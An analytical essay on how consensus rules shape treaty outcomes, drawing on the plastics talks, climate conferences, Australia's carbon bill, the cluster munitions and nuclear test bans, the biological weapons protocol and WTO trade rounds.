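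The document also includes concessions to ambitious and poorer states: a new fund, in brackets, and optional language for phasing out products that contain harmful chemicals. Cordano says he wants a treaty everyone can accept. Formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

### Has refusal brought a stronger text?

The ambitious states refused the Geneva draft of 13 August, and the draft of 15 August was better from their point of view. That improvement lasted about a day. The text has since moved the other way, and by December 2026 it contained an explicit exclusion that neither Geneva draft had. Most of the people who call the new documents weaker are campaigners, but the wording on production supports their view. The head of an American plastics industry group, by contrast, called the revised document a positive procedural step.

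Refusing may still have been the right choice. If the text of 13 August was as empty as Zepeda said, the ambitious states gave up very little by turning it down. In the two-period example, refusal was hard to justify because the weak text was worth 2 per period. If the text is worth nothing, accepting is worth 9r and refusing is worth 9p, so a state should refuse whenever it thinks a strong text is more likely to come from new talks than from strengthening the weak one. A treaty with no right to vote would have had a low r, but p looks low as well. Oil producers appear content without a treaty, so delay puts little pressure on them, and the ambitious states have not yet found anything else that does.

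They could negotiate a treaty among themselves, outside the UN process. Dialogue Earth mentions the landmine ban treaty as a precedent but warns that such an agreement might not attract large producers such as China.

### Copenhagen and Cancún

Ian Fry, who spoke for Tuvalu in Geneva, had been through something similar in Copenhagen in December 2009. Governments met there to agree on what should follow the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets, which bound only richer countries. On the last day, the leaders of fewer than thirty countries wrote a short text, the Copenhagen Accord. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled its final terms.

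The states that wanted a weaker deal got their way before the text reached the full conference. Earlier drafts had included a goal of halving the world's emissions by 2050, with cuts of 80% for rich countries. China and India resisted these figures, and the final text left them out, along with a deadline for turning the deal into a binding treaty. The United States would not accept binding targets unless China took on commitments too. The Accord recognised the aim of keeping warming below 2°C, invited countries to list their own emission pledges, and promised poorer countries money, rising to a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020.

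When the Danish chair presented the Accord to the full conference overnight, Fry objected first, on behalf of Tuvalu, a chain of low islands that wanted warming limited to 1.5°C. He likened the money on offer to thirty pieces of silver for betraying his people. Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan also refused to accept the Accord, complaining that it was too weak and that a small group had written it without them.

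The climate conference has never adopted its voting rule, so it takes decisions of this kind by consensus. After hours of argument, it "took note" of the Accord, meaning that it acknowledged the text without adopting it. More than 100 countries later associated themselves with the Accord anyway.

Copenhagen fits the second pattern, though imperfectly. Negotiators had weakened the text to win over one bloc, and only those who thought it did too little refused it in the final session. But the objections to secrecy were also sincere, and a stronger text drafted in secret might have drawn them too.

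The Maldives, another low-lying island state that wanted a 1.5°C limit, urged the conference to adopt the Accord. It held about the same position as Tuvalu on the 0-to-10 line and faced about the same danger. The two governments evidently disagreed about what would happen if the Accord failed, or about what they would lose by accepting it.

A year later, in Cancún, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, presided over a conference that turned much of the Accord into formal decisions. Only Bolivia objected. Its negotiator, Pablo Solón, argued that the pledges would allow disastrous warming and that the conference could not adopt anything without his country's consent. Espinosa replied that consensus did not give one country a veto. She noted the objection and declared the decisions adopted, to loud applause. Bolivia said it would take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

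How a consensus rule is applied therefore depends partly on what the chair thinks the delegations will tolerate. Espinosa could overrule one small state that no longer had its allies from the year before. The plastics chair faces the United States, Saudi Arabia and a bloc of other producers, and they would probably stop participating if the chair ruled against them.

### Fossil fuels at COP30 and COP31

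Countries have since had a similar dispute over fossil fuels at the annual UN climate conferences, known as COPs. At COP30, in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a "roadmap" for moving away from coal, oil and gas. Oil producers, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, opposed it. An early draft included the roadmap as an option, but a later draft dropped it. About 30 countries then wrote to the Brazilian hosts that they could not support a text without a roadmap.

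The final agreement did not mention fossil fuels, but it promised more money for adapting to climate change, which poorer countries wanted. Colombia protested in the closing session and forced a suspension, but the decisions stood, and Brazil offered to write a roadmap outside the formal process. As at Copenhagen, negotiators weakened the text for one side and angered the other, but this time most of the angry states accepted a weak agreement rather than have none.

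COP31, held in Turkey in November 2026, ended worse. KSL describes it as a collapse over fossil fuels, and Ocean Conservancy as a failure to reach an agreement on them. Either side could have caused that alone by withholding consent, so the failure does not by itself show that both sides were opposed.

### Australia's carbon-trading bill

International talks rarely produce counted votes, but Australia's Parliament did in the same month as the Copenhagen talks. Kevin Rudd's Labor government wanted a carbon-trading scheme that would require large polluters to hold a permit for each tonne they emitted. The scheme would have cut emissions by 5% from their 2000 level by 2020, or by up to 25% if other countries agreed to act. Labor had no majority in the Senate. The conservative opposition, the Coalition, thought the scheme would cost too much. The Greens, who had five senators, wanted a cut of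 at least 25% whatever other countries did.

The Senate rejected the scheme in August 2009. Labor then negotiated with the Coalition's leader, Malcolm Turnbull, and offered industry more compensation, which made the scheme even less acceptable to the Greens. On 1 December Turnbull lost the leadership by one vote to Tony Abbott, who opposed the deal. The Senate rejected the scheme again the next day. Two Coalition senators voted for it, but the Greens and the rest of the Coalition voted against it.

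| Senate vote | For | Against | If the five Greens had voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2009 | 30 | 42 | 35 to 37, defeated |
| 2 December 2009 | 33 | 41 | 38 to 36, passed |

The Greens' votes were therefore decisive in December but not in August. This assumes the two rebels would still have supported the bill if their votes had passed it over their own party's opposition. They might not have, since it is easier to rebel on a bill that is certain to fail.

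Christine Milne, the Greens' climate spokesperson, said the party opposed the scheme because it would lock in failure by giving polluters long-term expectations and generous compensation that later governments would struggle to take back.

At first, they seemed to have been right. Labor shelved the scheme in 2010 and lost its majority in the lower house that August. Julia Gillard, who had replaced Rudd as prime minister, needed the Greens' support to govern, and they helped design a new law. It passed the Senate in November 2011 by 36 votes to 32. From July 2012 large polluters paid a fixed price of A$23 a tonne for their emissions, with a trading scheme due to replace the fixed price later. The law kept the 5% target for 2020 but raised the 2050 target from 60% to 80%. Related laws set up an independent adviser on targets and a A$10 billion fund for clean energy.

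Abbott campaigned against the "carbon tax" and won the 2013 election. The Senate repealed the carbon price in July 2014 by 39 votes to 32, two years after it began, but the clean-energy fund survived.

Labor politicians have blamed the Greens ever since for a lost decade of climate policy. They argue that if a scheme had started in 2011, businesses and voters would have got used to it before Abbott could attack it. The Greens reply that Labor chose to bargain with the Coalition instead of with them, and that Abbott would have repealed the weaker scheme too. They add that the 2009 bill would not have created the clean-energy fund. In early 2010 the Greens offered Labor a temporary fixed carbon price, although the two parties together were two votes short of a Senate majority.

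Both sides' arguments depend on a guess about whether Abbott would have spared the older scheme. The Greens' case is weaker as a defence of their December 2009 decision, because they could not have known the next election would give them such influence over a government. They were right that a stronger law was possible within two years, but its strength did not help it survive a change of government. A state that refuses a weak treaty in the hope of a strong one has to consider both how likely the strong one is and how long it would last.

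The Greens faced a similar choice in 2023, when another Labor government proposed tighter emission limits for large industrial sites. They demanded a ban on new coal and gas projects. Labor refused but agreed to a ceiling on the sites' total emissions, and this time the Greens voted yes.

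## What happened in arms control?

The states that want a strong plastics treaty have so far stayed in talks where any government can block an agreement. In arms control, governments in a similar position have several times left such talks and written a treaty among themselves. Cluster munitions are the most useful example, because the states that stayed then tried to agree on a weaker treaty, and many of those that had left returned to stop that treaty.

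### A ban written in Dublin

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and go on killing people for years, as landmines do. States first discussed limits on them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members can add protocols on particular weapons. A protocol binds only the states that ratify it, but members can adopt one only by consensus.

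Opponents of landmines had already given up on the CCW once. In 1996 its members agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them, so Canada and like-minded governments negotiated a ban elsewhere, which 122 countries signed in 1997. Norway later did the same for cluster munitions. The United States had opposed negotiating a protocol on cluster munitions within the CCW, but in 2007 it responded to Norway's initiative by asking for one, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, an account by the British campaign group Article 36. By then, governments could negotiate a treaty elsewhere if the CCW failed to agree on one.

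In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of the weapons and requires members to clear unexploded ones from their land. The United States did not attend. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the main coalition for the ban, reported that American officials were lobbying hard in other capitals and that diplomats spoke of phone calls from President Bush. The lobbying had limited success, and Britain announced during the conference that it would give up cluster munitions it had recently used in Iraq.

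The Americans' main gain was Article 21, which lets members "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that may use cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch called this a loophole, vague enough to let a member help the United States use the weapons. The article weakened the ban somewhat but probably increased participation, since many American allies expected to fight alongside American troops. By late 2011, 20 of NATO's 28 members had joined the ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011).

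### The protocol that failed

The United States, Russia, China, India and other large holders stayed outside the ban. The CCW talks continued but failed to produce a protocol in November 2008. The draft allowed a transition of up to 20 years, and 25 states jointly called it unacceptable. Russia and India also had serious objections, according to a campaigners' statement published by Human Rights Watch.

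In 2010 a new chair, Jesus Domingo of the Philippines, proposed that states give up cluster munitions made before 1980. They could keep newer ones if the submunitions had at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruction mechanism, or if no more than 1% of them failed to explode. The June version of the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011) contains these exemptions.

The United Nations' *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011), as amended that November, let a state that could not yet comply with the rules on newer weapons postpone compliance for eight years, and then for four more. In the meantime, the state could use its non-compliant weapons only to defend its territory or honour existing security agreements, and only with high-level approval. A review clause committed members to "endeavour to agree on comprehensive prohibitions and restrictions" later. Another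 clause preserved the duties of the Dublin convention's members.

Some states with large stocks of cluster munitions thought the draft protocol demanded too much. The Arms Control Association's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reports that Pakistan called the 1980 cut-off "arbitrary" and "discriminatory", and that a Russian delegate put the cost to producers at billions of dollars. By the end, though, China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea supported the draft at least tacitly, and the United States supported it strongly.

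States that had joined the ban led the opposition from those who thought the draft too weak, objecting above all that it let countries keep using newer weapons. Human Rights Watch warned that states would, for the first time, be agreeing to an instrument weaker than an existing one on the same subject. Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, also said the draft was "going back on standards already set", according to the Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*.

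Israel's delegate called this argument puzzling, because states outside the ban had no specific limits on cluster munitions and any rule would be a step forward for them. France, a member of the ban, argued that regulating a practice does not always legitimise it, just as a ceiling on emissions does not legitimise pollution up to that level. Both replies appear in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011). But France also said that the ban's political force lay in stigma, because the main users would not join. If stigma was the only way the ban could influence those users, its supporters had good reason to protect that stigma.

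The two sides also disagreed about the draft's depth. India said it would affect states holding more than 85% of the world's cluster munitions. The American delegation said the 1980 rule alone would cover over 2 million of its weapons, and Ukraine said the draft would prohibit more than 60% of its 700,000 tons. Opponents replied that these weapons were obsolete, and one diplomat said banning them would help civilians only if somebody intended to use them. Observers also told the Arms Control Association that American policy already met, and in some cases exceeded, the draft's requirements. The draft therefore had little depth for the United States but more for Ukraine, which said compliance would be difficult and costly.

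Austria, Mexico and Norway, which opposed Domingo's draft, submitted an alternative in July 2011 that was less legally binding and did not define cluster munitions. States that only wanted stricter rules would be unlikely to propose such a text. They seem to have preferred a vague text to a detailed one that authorised weapons they had banned. Israel's delegate thought that a few states wanted no protocol at all.

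On the last afternoon, 25 November, the American delegate, Phillip Spector, tried to meet the objection by proposing to delete the word "use" from the main prohibitions. The protocol would then govern stocks, production and transfers, but not use. If the opponents had objected only to legitimising the use of these weapons, this should have won them over.

After a fifty-minute break, Costa Rica read a joint statement from 50 states rejecting the new text. They said it offered "no added humanitarian value" because it let states go on producing harmful munitions and no longer restricted their use in any way. Spector's deletion had removed a prohibition along with the permission. The 50 states also complained that they had received the amendments only hours before the end, so their refusal is poor evidence of what they would have accepted with more time.

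The president of the conference then asked whether anyone opposed adopting the amended draft. Nigeria's observer said that, in a less enlightened setting, the question could sound like asking any country willing to oppose the United States to stand up. Several delegations repeated that there was no consensus, and the president dropped the protocol.

The ban's members were divided. Germany and Australia had been willing to work with Domingo's draft. The government of Ireland, which had hosted the Dublin conference, told its parliament that it had been ready to negotiate a protocol compatible with the ban (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2012). Denmark was one of the 50 states that backed the joint statement, but its delegate also said failure would be in nobody's interests.

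The ban made it easier for the ambitious states to refuse a deal in 2011. Failure in 2006 would have left them with no treaty on cluster munitions, but by 2011 they already had the one they preferred. Norway's initiative had therefore given them less reason to accept a deal in the old forum, even though it had given the reluctant states a reason to seek one there.

### What the ban achieved without the largest holders

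By September 2026 the ban on cluster munitions had 112 parties. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. According to the Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), 42 parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, 1.49 million munitions in total. Britain, Germany and France had all been major users, producers or stockpilers, so the ban made some members give up weapons they would otherwise have kept.

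The treaty has had less visible effect on states outside it. In 2008 Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch predicted that cluster munitions were "headed for obsolescence, fast". Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them. They killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest annual totals on record. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In August 2026 it told Congress of a planned transfer of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions (Handicap International, 2026).

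Lithuania became the first member to leave the cluster munitions ban on 6 March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. It had no cluster munitions, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Lithuania* (2025), so leaving restored its freedom to acquire them. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that no state had previously renounced a global humanitarian treaty. Poland left the landmine ban in February 2026, according to an Amnesty International article carried by Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania’s departure from the Convention on Cluster Munition creates dangers*. States that fear an attack by one of the largest military powers evidently find it harder to keep a ban those powers have not joined.

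The protocol's text would have prohibited more American weapons than all the ban's members together have destroyed, but it might have changed little in Ukraine. If it had taken effect in 2013, states could have postponed the rules on newer weapons until 2025. Until then, Ukraine could have used its non-compliant weapons to defend its territory, and both armies could have used newer ones with safeguards. The draft would have prohibited using pre-1980 weapons from the start. Spector's last amendments removed that rule, although states would still have had to give up the old stocks.

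France's delegate called the protocol's failure a gamble that the ban alone would restrain these weapons. The ban has not restrained the states outside it, but the protocol's terms give little reason to think the protocol would have restrained them either.

### The nuclear test ban

Governments also had to move the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty out of a consensus forum, but here most of the major powers wanted the text and one state blocked it. They negotiated it from 1994 to 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Its main article obliges each member not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026).

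India thought the draft test-ban treaty was too weak. According to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*, India wanted to delete the word "explosion" because countries with advanced laboratories could go on improving their weapons through computer simulation and experiments too small to set off a nuclear chain reaction. India also wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to disarm within a set period. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said in August 1996 that India had sought a commitment to negotiate disarmament "within a reasonable period of time", without prescribing a specific date (United Nations, *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told*, 1996).

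India also objected that the treaty demanded too much of India. In June, Ghose had said that her country could accept no restraint on its nuclear capability while others refused to eliminate theirs, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). India wanted the existing nuclear powers to accept strict duties before it accepted any.

RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American ambassador called India "insincere" and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 fit that view, but they also fit what Ghose had said openly about refusing restraint. Nobody granted India's demands for disarmament, so it is unknown whether India would then have signed.

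Other states shared India's complaints but were willing to accept the draft. Pakistan wanted a wider ban and firmer disarmament commitments but was prepared to endorse the draft as a first step. Egypt listed similar shortcomings and still supported adoption, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *124th plenary meeting* (1996).

In August India blocked the draft in Geneva. Supporters of the draft then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996). Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting no.

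The supporters had bypassed India's veto over adoption, but the text gave India a veto over entry into force. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors. Ghose said negotiators had changed this provision after India announced its refusal, at the insistence of a few countries that wanted to impose obligations on India. The rule could not bind India without its consent, but it let others blame India for holding up the treaty.

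The rule was meant to reassure states that they would not have to stop testing while a rival remained free to continue. Belarus, for example, wanted the treaty to take effect only once every state with relevant nuclear capabilities had accepted it. Antonio de Icaza, the Mexican diplomat who led discussions on the issue, warned in June 1996 that a single state could then delay the treaty for reasons unrelated to testing.

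Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 brought the number of parties to 179, but nine of the 44 named states are not among them, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Seven of these nine states, all except India and North Korea, voted for the treaty in 1996. Voting yes carried little risk for them because they could still prevent the treaty from taking effect.

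The US Senate refused to approve ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 51 senators voting against and 48 in favour. Opponents said the treaty was too weak to catch cheats, because monitors might miss a small underground explosion, and too restrictive for the United States, which might one day need to test its ageing warheads to be sure they still worked. Richard Lugar, a Republican who usually supported arms control, gave both reasons for voting no. The two objections are consistent, because the treaty would restrain only the United States if its rivals secretly broke the ban while it complied.

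One country's refusal can also help another justify its own. When Russia withdrew its ratification, it said it was mirroring the American position, according to the Arms Control Association.

Even so, the treaty has probably had some effect. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than a dozen in the past three decades. The treaty cannot account for all of this decline, because the main powers had begun to stop testing before they signed it. The delay in its entry into force also prevents on-site inspections from beginning. Late in 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing.

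### One state with both complaints

In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention as both too weak and too intrusive. The 1972 convention bans biological weapons but has no system for checking that members comply. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add one, again under a consensus rule. The protocol would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. By 24 July speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had supported the chair's compromise text as the basis for a decision.

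The next day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support it, even with changes. His statement appears in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001), a State Department publication. Mahley said that thousands of American sites, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant to the convention. The protocol would cover an almost random selection of such sites. Inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons, so they would be unlikely to catch a country that was cheating.

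Mahley then argued that the same visits would endanger the United States. It had the largest declared biological defence programme, and inspectors might learn the programme's secrets. They might also learn private firms' secrets, since even the layout of a production line can reveal a commercial advantage.

These complaints are compatible if stricter inspections are more burdensome without catching many more cheats. Suppose each step up the 0-to-10 line harms American laboratories and firms by 1 point and improves American security by only 0.2. A text at x is then worth −0.8x to the United States, so any text above 0 is worse than no treaty. Mahley took a similar position, saying that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

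The argument has a sound technical basis. Kenneth Ward, a former deputy head of the American delegation, explains in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that a single room of equipment could make enough of an agent for a devastating attack, and that nearly all of that equipment has legitimate uses. But the conclusion depends on what the protocol was for. Although the Clinton administration had also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, it thought greater openness might deter some violations. On that view, the 0.2 in the example is too low.

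Ward argues that the talks would have failed even without Mahley's speech. Russia wanted the protocol to set quantities of germs and toxins below which a state would count as compliant, which Ward suspected was meant to protect an illegal programme. China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted to replace national export controls with common rules, and Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security. In May 2001 a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan asked to return to an older draft full of unresolved options. Some of these states thought the protocol's inspections were too strong and its promises of trade and technology too weak.

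Ward was defending the record of a delegation he had helped to lead, and his account does not rule out another outcome. He acknowledges that in the chemical weapons and test-ban talks, critics of the chair's text won late concessions before the negotiators finished a treaty. He thinks the dissatisfaction was wider and deeper this time. That may be true, but because the United States refused the protocol, the other critics never had to show whether they would have blocked it themselves.

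### Leaving the forum or waiting for named states

After years of frustration with disarmament talks that required consensus, supporters of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty negotiated it at a UN conference that could decide by vote.

| Text | Could one state block adoption? | Condition for taking effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban (1997) | No | Any 40 ratifications | In force, without the United States, Russia or China |
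| Cluster munitions ban (2008) | No | Any 30 ratifications | In force, without the largest holders |
| Nuclear ban (2017) | No | Any 50 ratifications | In force, without any nuclear-armed state |
| Test ban (1996) | Yes in Geneva, no in the General Assembly | Ratification by 44 named states | Adopted but not in force |
| Biological protocol (2001) | Yes | None agreed | Never adopted |
| Cluster munitions protocol (2011) | Yes | Any 20 ratifications | Never adopted |

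States can get a treaty adopted by leaving a consensus forum, but the treaty's value then depends on who joins. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions can do good with partial membership, because a country that destroys its own weapons and clears its own land protects civilians whatever other countries do. The nuclear ban requires less change from its members, because none of them has nuclear weapons and almost all had already promised under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any. Its supporters mainly hope to stigmatise other countries' nuclear weapons. States have joined it more slowly than they joined the main earlier treaties on weapons of mass destruction, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026).

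The test ban's supporters lost much less participation by moving the treaty to the General Assembly than Norway's initiative did, because they were trying to bypass India rather than most of the major powers. They then gave up much of that advantage by requiring 44 particular states to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. According to a joint statement published by Japan's Foreign Ministry, 35 of the 44 have ratified, so a rule requiring any 35 of them would be satisfied today. But some governments might have refused to adopt a treaty with that rule. Pakistan, for instance, said in 1996 that it would accept no unilateral obligations. Under a looser rule, the treaty might have taken effect without the rivals whose restraint made it worth joining.

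Supporters of the biological protocol could have tried to adopt it without the United States but did not. A treaty among willing states would have been less useful here than for landmines, because the protocol's main purpose was to check states under suspicion. The United States suspected Russia, China and Iran, and all three had objected to parts of the inspection system. If they had stayed out, inspectors would have spent their time in the countries that worried people least. Biological weapons are a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful participant largely determines the result for all. A single hidden programme could endanger every member of even a very strict treaty.

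## What happened in trade talks?

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its 166 members, also works by consensus. Its founding agreement lets members vote when they cannot agree, but they almost never do.

For the Doha Round, a set of talks that began in Qatar in 2001, members added the "single undertaking", a rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed (Grammling, *Major setback for WTO's Doha Round*, 2008). The rule lets a country accept a loss on one subject in return for a gain on another. In an earlier round, for example, the United States won protection for patents and copyrights by opening its clothing market to poorer countries. But the rule also lets a dispute over one subject hold up all the others, as happened in July 2008.

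### Nine days in July 2008

Trade ministers met in Geneva on 21 July 2008 to settle the main cuts in tariffs and farm subsidies. The fullest account comes from the journalist Paul Blustein, who interviewed many of the participants for *The Nine-Day Misadventure of the Most Favored Nations* (2008). By the third day Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, had moved the bargaining to a group of seven: the United States, the European Union, Brazil, India, China, Japan and Australia. On 25 July he gave them a one-page compromise.

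The most contentious line concerned a "special safeguard" for farm products. Each WTO member promises a ceiling on its tariff for each product. The safeguard would let developing countries temporarily exceed some ceilings when imports surged. India's ceiling on apples, for instance, was 50%. Under Lamy's terms, India could have charged up to 65% once apple imports reached 140% of their average over the previous three years. It could normally have exceeded a ceiling only if prices were also falling, and on no more than 2.5% of its products in any year.

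The United States first wanted a trigger of 150%, according to *Behind the July failure of the WTO's Doha talks* (Khor, 2008). The G-33, a group of developing countries that included India and China, wanted 110%, according to *WTO Mini-Ministerial Ends in Collapse* (Scoop, 2008). *Safeguards deal rift jeopardises Doha trade talks* (Kanth, 2008) reported that by the last day India was proposing 115% and the United States would not go below 140%.

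| Proposal | Imports needed, if the recent average is 100 |
|---|---|
| United States, at first | 150 |
| Lamy's compromise | 140 |
| India, on the last day | 115 |
| G-33 | 110 |

Kamal Nath, India's commerce minister, thought 140% made the safeguard too hard to use. He said India tracked its imports so poorly that farmers would be ruined before the government noticed a 40% rise. American negotiators thought a much lower trigger would make it too easy for countries to block trade that was growing normally and break promises they had made in earlier rounds. American farm groups disliked even Lamy's version, because it let tariffs exceed the old ceilings at all.

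Both sides had a point, because the trigger measured the growth in imports rather than the growth in total supply. Baldwin (2009), in *The botched Doha Round negotiations on a Special Safeguard Mechanism*, shows that the same rise in imports can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on their share of the market. If imports supply 10% of a market, a 10% rise in them adds only 1% to the total supply, and a 40% rise adds 4%. If imports supply 90%, the same rises add 9% and 36%. A 110% trigger would therefore allow higher tariffs in the first market when farmers had barely felt a change, while a 140% trigger would forbid them in the second until farmers had suffered badly.

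Baldwin also checked how often India would have met a 110% trigger. He compared imports of 14 products with their recent averages in each year from 2004 to 2007. Imports reached 110% of the average in 17 of the 56 cases. He could find the size of the Indian market for eight of those 17, and in four of the eight, the extra imports were less than 1% of consumption. The sample is small, but it supports the American fear of frequent false alarms.

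An older safeguard, used mainly by rich countries, already dealt with this problem. South Centre's *The WTO's July 2008 Mini-Ministerial* (2008) gives its triggers as 125% where imports supply less than 10% of the market, 110% where they supply 10% to 30%, and 105% above that. According to Baldwin, India had proposed something similar in 2001. But in 2005 ministers agreed on a trigger that depended only on the quantity or price of imports, and he thought it was too late to change it by 2008. The ministers therefore negotiated over one number, although two would have served them better.

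### Rival explanations of the collapse

The talks ended on 29 July, and Lamy blamed the deadlock over the trigger. Several people who followed the talks closely thought the real cause was something else.

Khor reports a widespread suspicion that the United States wanted the talks to fail before they reached the next item, cotton. American negotiators had accepted a 70% cut in the ceiling on their overall farm subsidies, and members had already agreed that cotton subsidies should fall faster than the rest. But Congress had just passed a farm law that protected payments to cotton growers. This suggests a motive, but those who hold the suspicion have produced no direct evidence that the United States acted on it.

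Blustein puts more weight on American lobbies. On 25 July, Susan Schwab, the US trade representative, told the seven, "As a package, I can do this", but warned that some points could still break the deal. The next morning, American farm and industry groups met in a Geneva hotel lobby and agreed that the package opened too few foreign markets. The National Association of Manufacturers' representative estimated that Brazil and similar countries would cut their actual industrial tariffs by only about a tenth over about nine years. That weekend, American officials asked China for more, including lower tariffs on cotton, and China refused. Schwab was much less willing to compromise afterwards.

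Robert Wolfe, in *The special safeguard fiasco in the WTO* (2009), blames poor preparation. Ministers had never discussed the safeguard's principles or its effects on trade before July 2008, so they took up incompatible positions as soon as they met.

The record does not support blaming India alone. Nath did tell Lamy "I reject everything" on 25 July, but more than a hundred developing countries soon registered similar concerns about the safeguard, according to South Centre. On 28 July, Lamy's aides suggested dropping the numbers from the safeguard. Under their proposal, a country could raise its tariff if imports did "demonstrable harm" to poor farmers, and neutral experts could overrule it. India was willing to work from this proposal, but Schwab refused it on her team's advice, telling Lamy it was "a total open door for abuse". Accounts of the final compromise differ. Blustein writes that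 the Americans, Australians, Indians and Chinese all rejected it, while Nath told reporters that officials had agreed on a text and Schwab had turned it down.

Blustein's explanation seems the strongest, because it accounts for the change in American behaviour over the weekend, and it is compatible with Wolfe's. It also makes the collapse a case of opposition from both sides, because the package opened markets too much for India and Argentina and too little for the American groups whose support Schwab needed in Congress.

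The package would have capped American farm subsidies at $14.5 billion a year, about twice what the United States was then spending. Brazil and China, in turn, complained that this cap was too high. Governments therefore wanted strict rules for their rivals and loose ones for themselves, as in the third pattern described earlier. The single undertaking was supposed to let them trade off these demands, but it also gave every government a reason to withhold concessions until it had seen everyone else's.

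Lamy counted 18 subjects on which positions had converged in July 2008, but none of them became binding that year. In December the chair of the farm talks lowered the trigger to 120%, but Lamy found too little support to recall the ministers, and members never completed the Doha Round.

### Each country sets its own timetable

In December 2013, WTO members meeting in Bali agreed on part of the Doha agenda without waiting for the rest. The Trade Facilitation Agreement is meant to reduce delays and paperwork at borders. For example, it requires customs authorities to publish their rules and let traders submit documents before goods arrive. It was the first WTO treaty to let developing countries set their own timelines for implementing it, according to Aduana News' *2026 Review of the Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026).

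Rich countries had to carry out the whole agreement as soon as it took effect. Each developing country instead sorts the measures into three categories.

| Category | When the duty begins |
|---|---|
| A | When the agreement takes effect, or a year later for the poorest countries |
| B | On a later date that the country chooses |
| C | On a later date that the country chooses, once it has received the help it needs |

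The country then tells the other members what it chose. For category C, it also says what help it needs, and donors report what they have arranged. A country that is falling behind can ask for more time or move a measure from B to C. If it still lacks the capacity after receiving help, an expert group examines the case, and the duty does not begin until the country can carry it out. Category C is therefore a conditional commitment, a duty that begins only if a defined event occurs.

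Members had set a deadline of 31 July 2014 for adopting the amendment that would add the agreement to the WTO's rulebook. India's newly elected government blocked it. The government wanted protection for a programme under which India buys grain from farmers at fixed prices and distributes it to the poor, which risked breaking WTO limits on subsidies. It had no serious objection to the customs rules themselves. At Bali, members had promised not to bring legal complaints against such programmes while they looked for a permanent solution, which they hoped to find by 2017. India feared that it would lose its leverage once the customs agreement was in place, and that the promise might then expire.

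India and the United States settled the dispute that November. Members confirmed that the promise would last until they adopted a permanent solution, and on 27 November they also adopted the customs amendment. India had gained a firmer guarantee without weakening the customs agreement. Its block had worked because other members wanted that agreement and could meet India's demand without giving up much.

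The agreement took effect in February 2017, after two thirds of members had ratified it. By early 2026, 162 of the 166 had done so, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement* (2026). Developing countries had by then committed to be carrying out 83.7% of the measures. The figure for all members was 87.4%, and it has since risen to 89%, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement*. Some 23 members had put about 160 measures in place ahead of schedule. But members had also made 364 requests for more time, three quarters of them for category C measures. About a third of all category C measures fall due between 2026 and 2030.

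Some timetables are very long, which the averages don't show. The WTO TFA Database (2026) lists one country with only 46.2% of its duties in effect. About a tenth of its duties begin between December 2026 and December 2035, and only if the country receives help.

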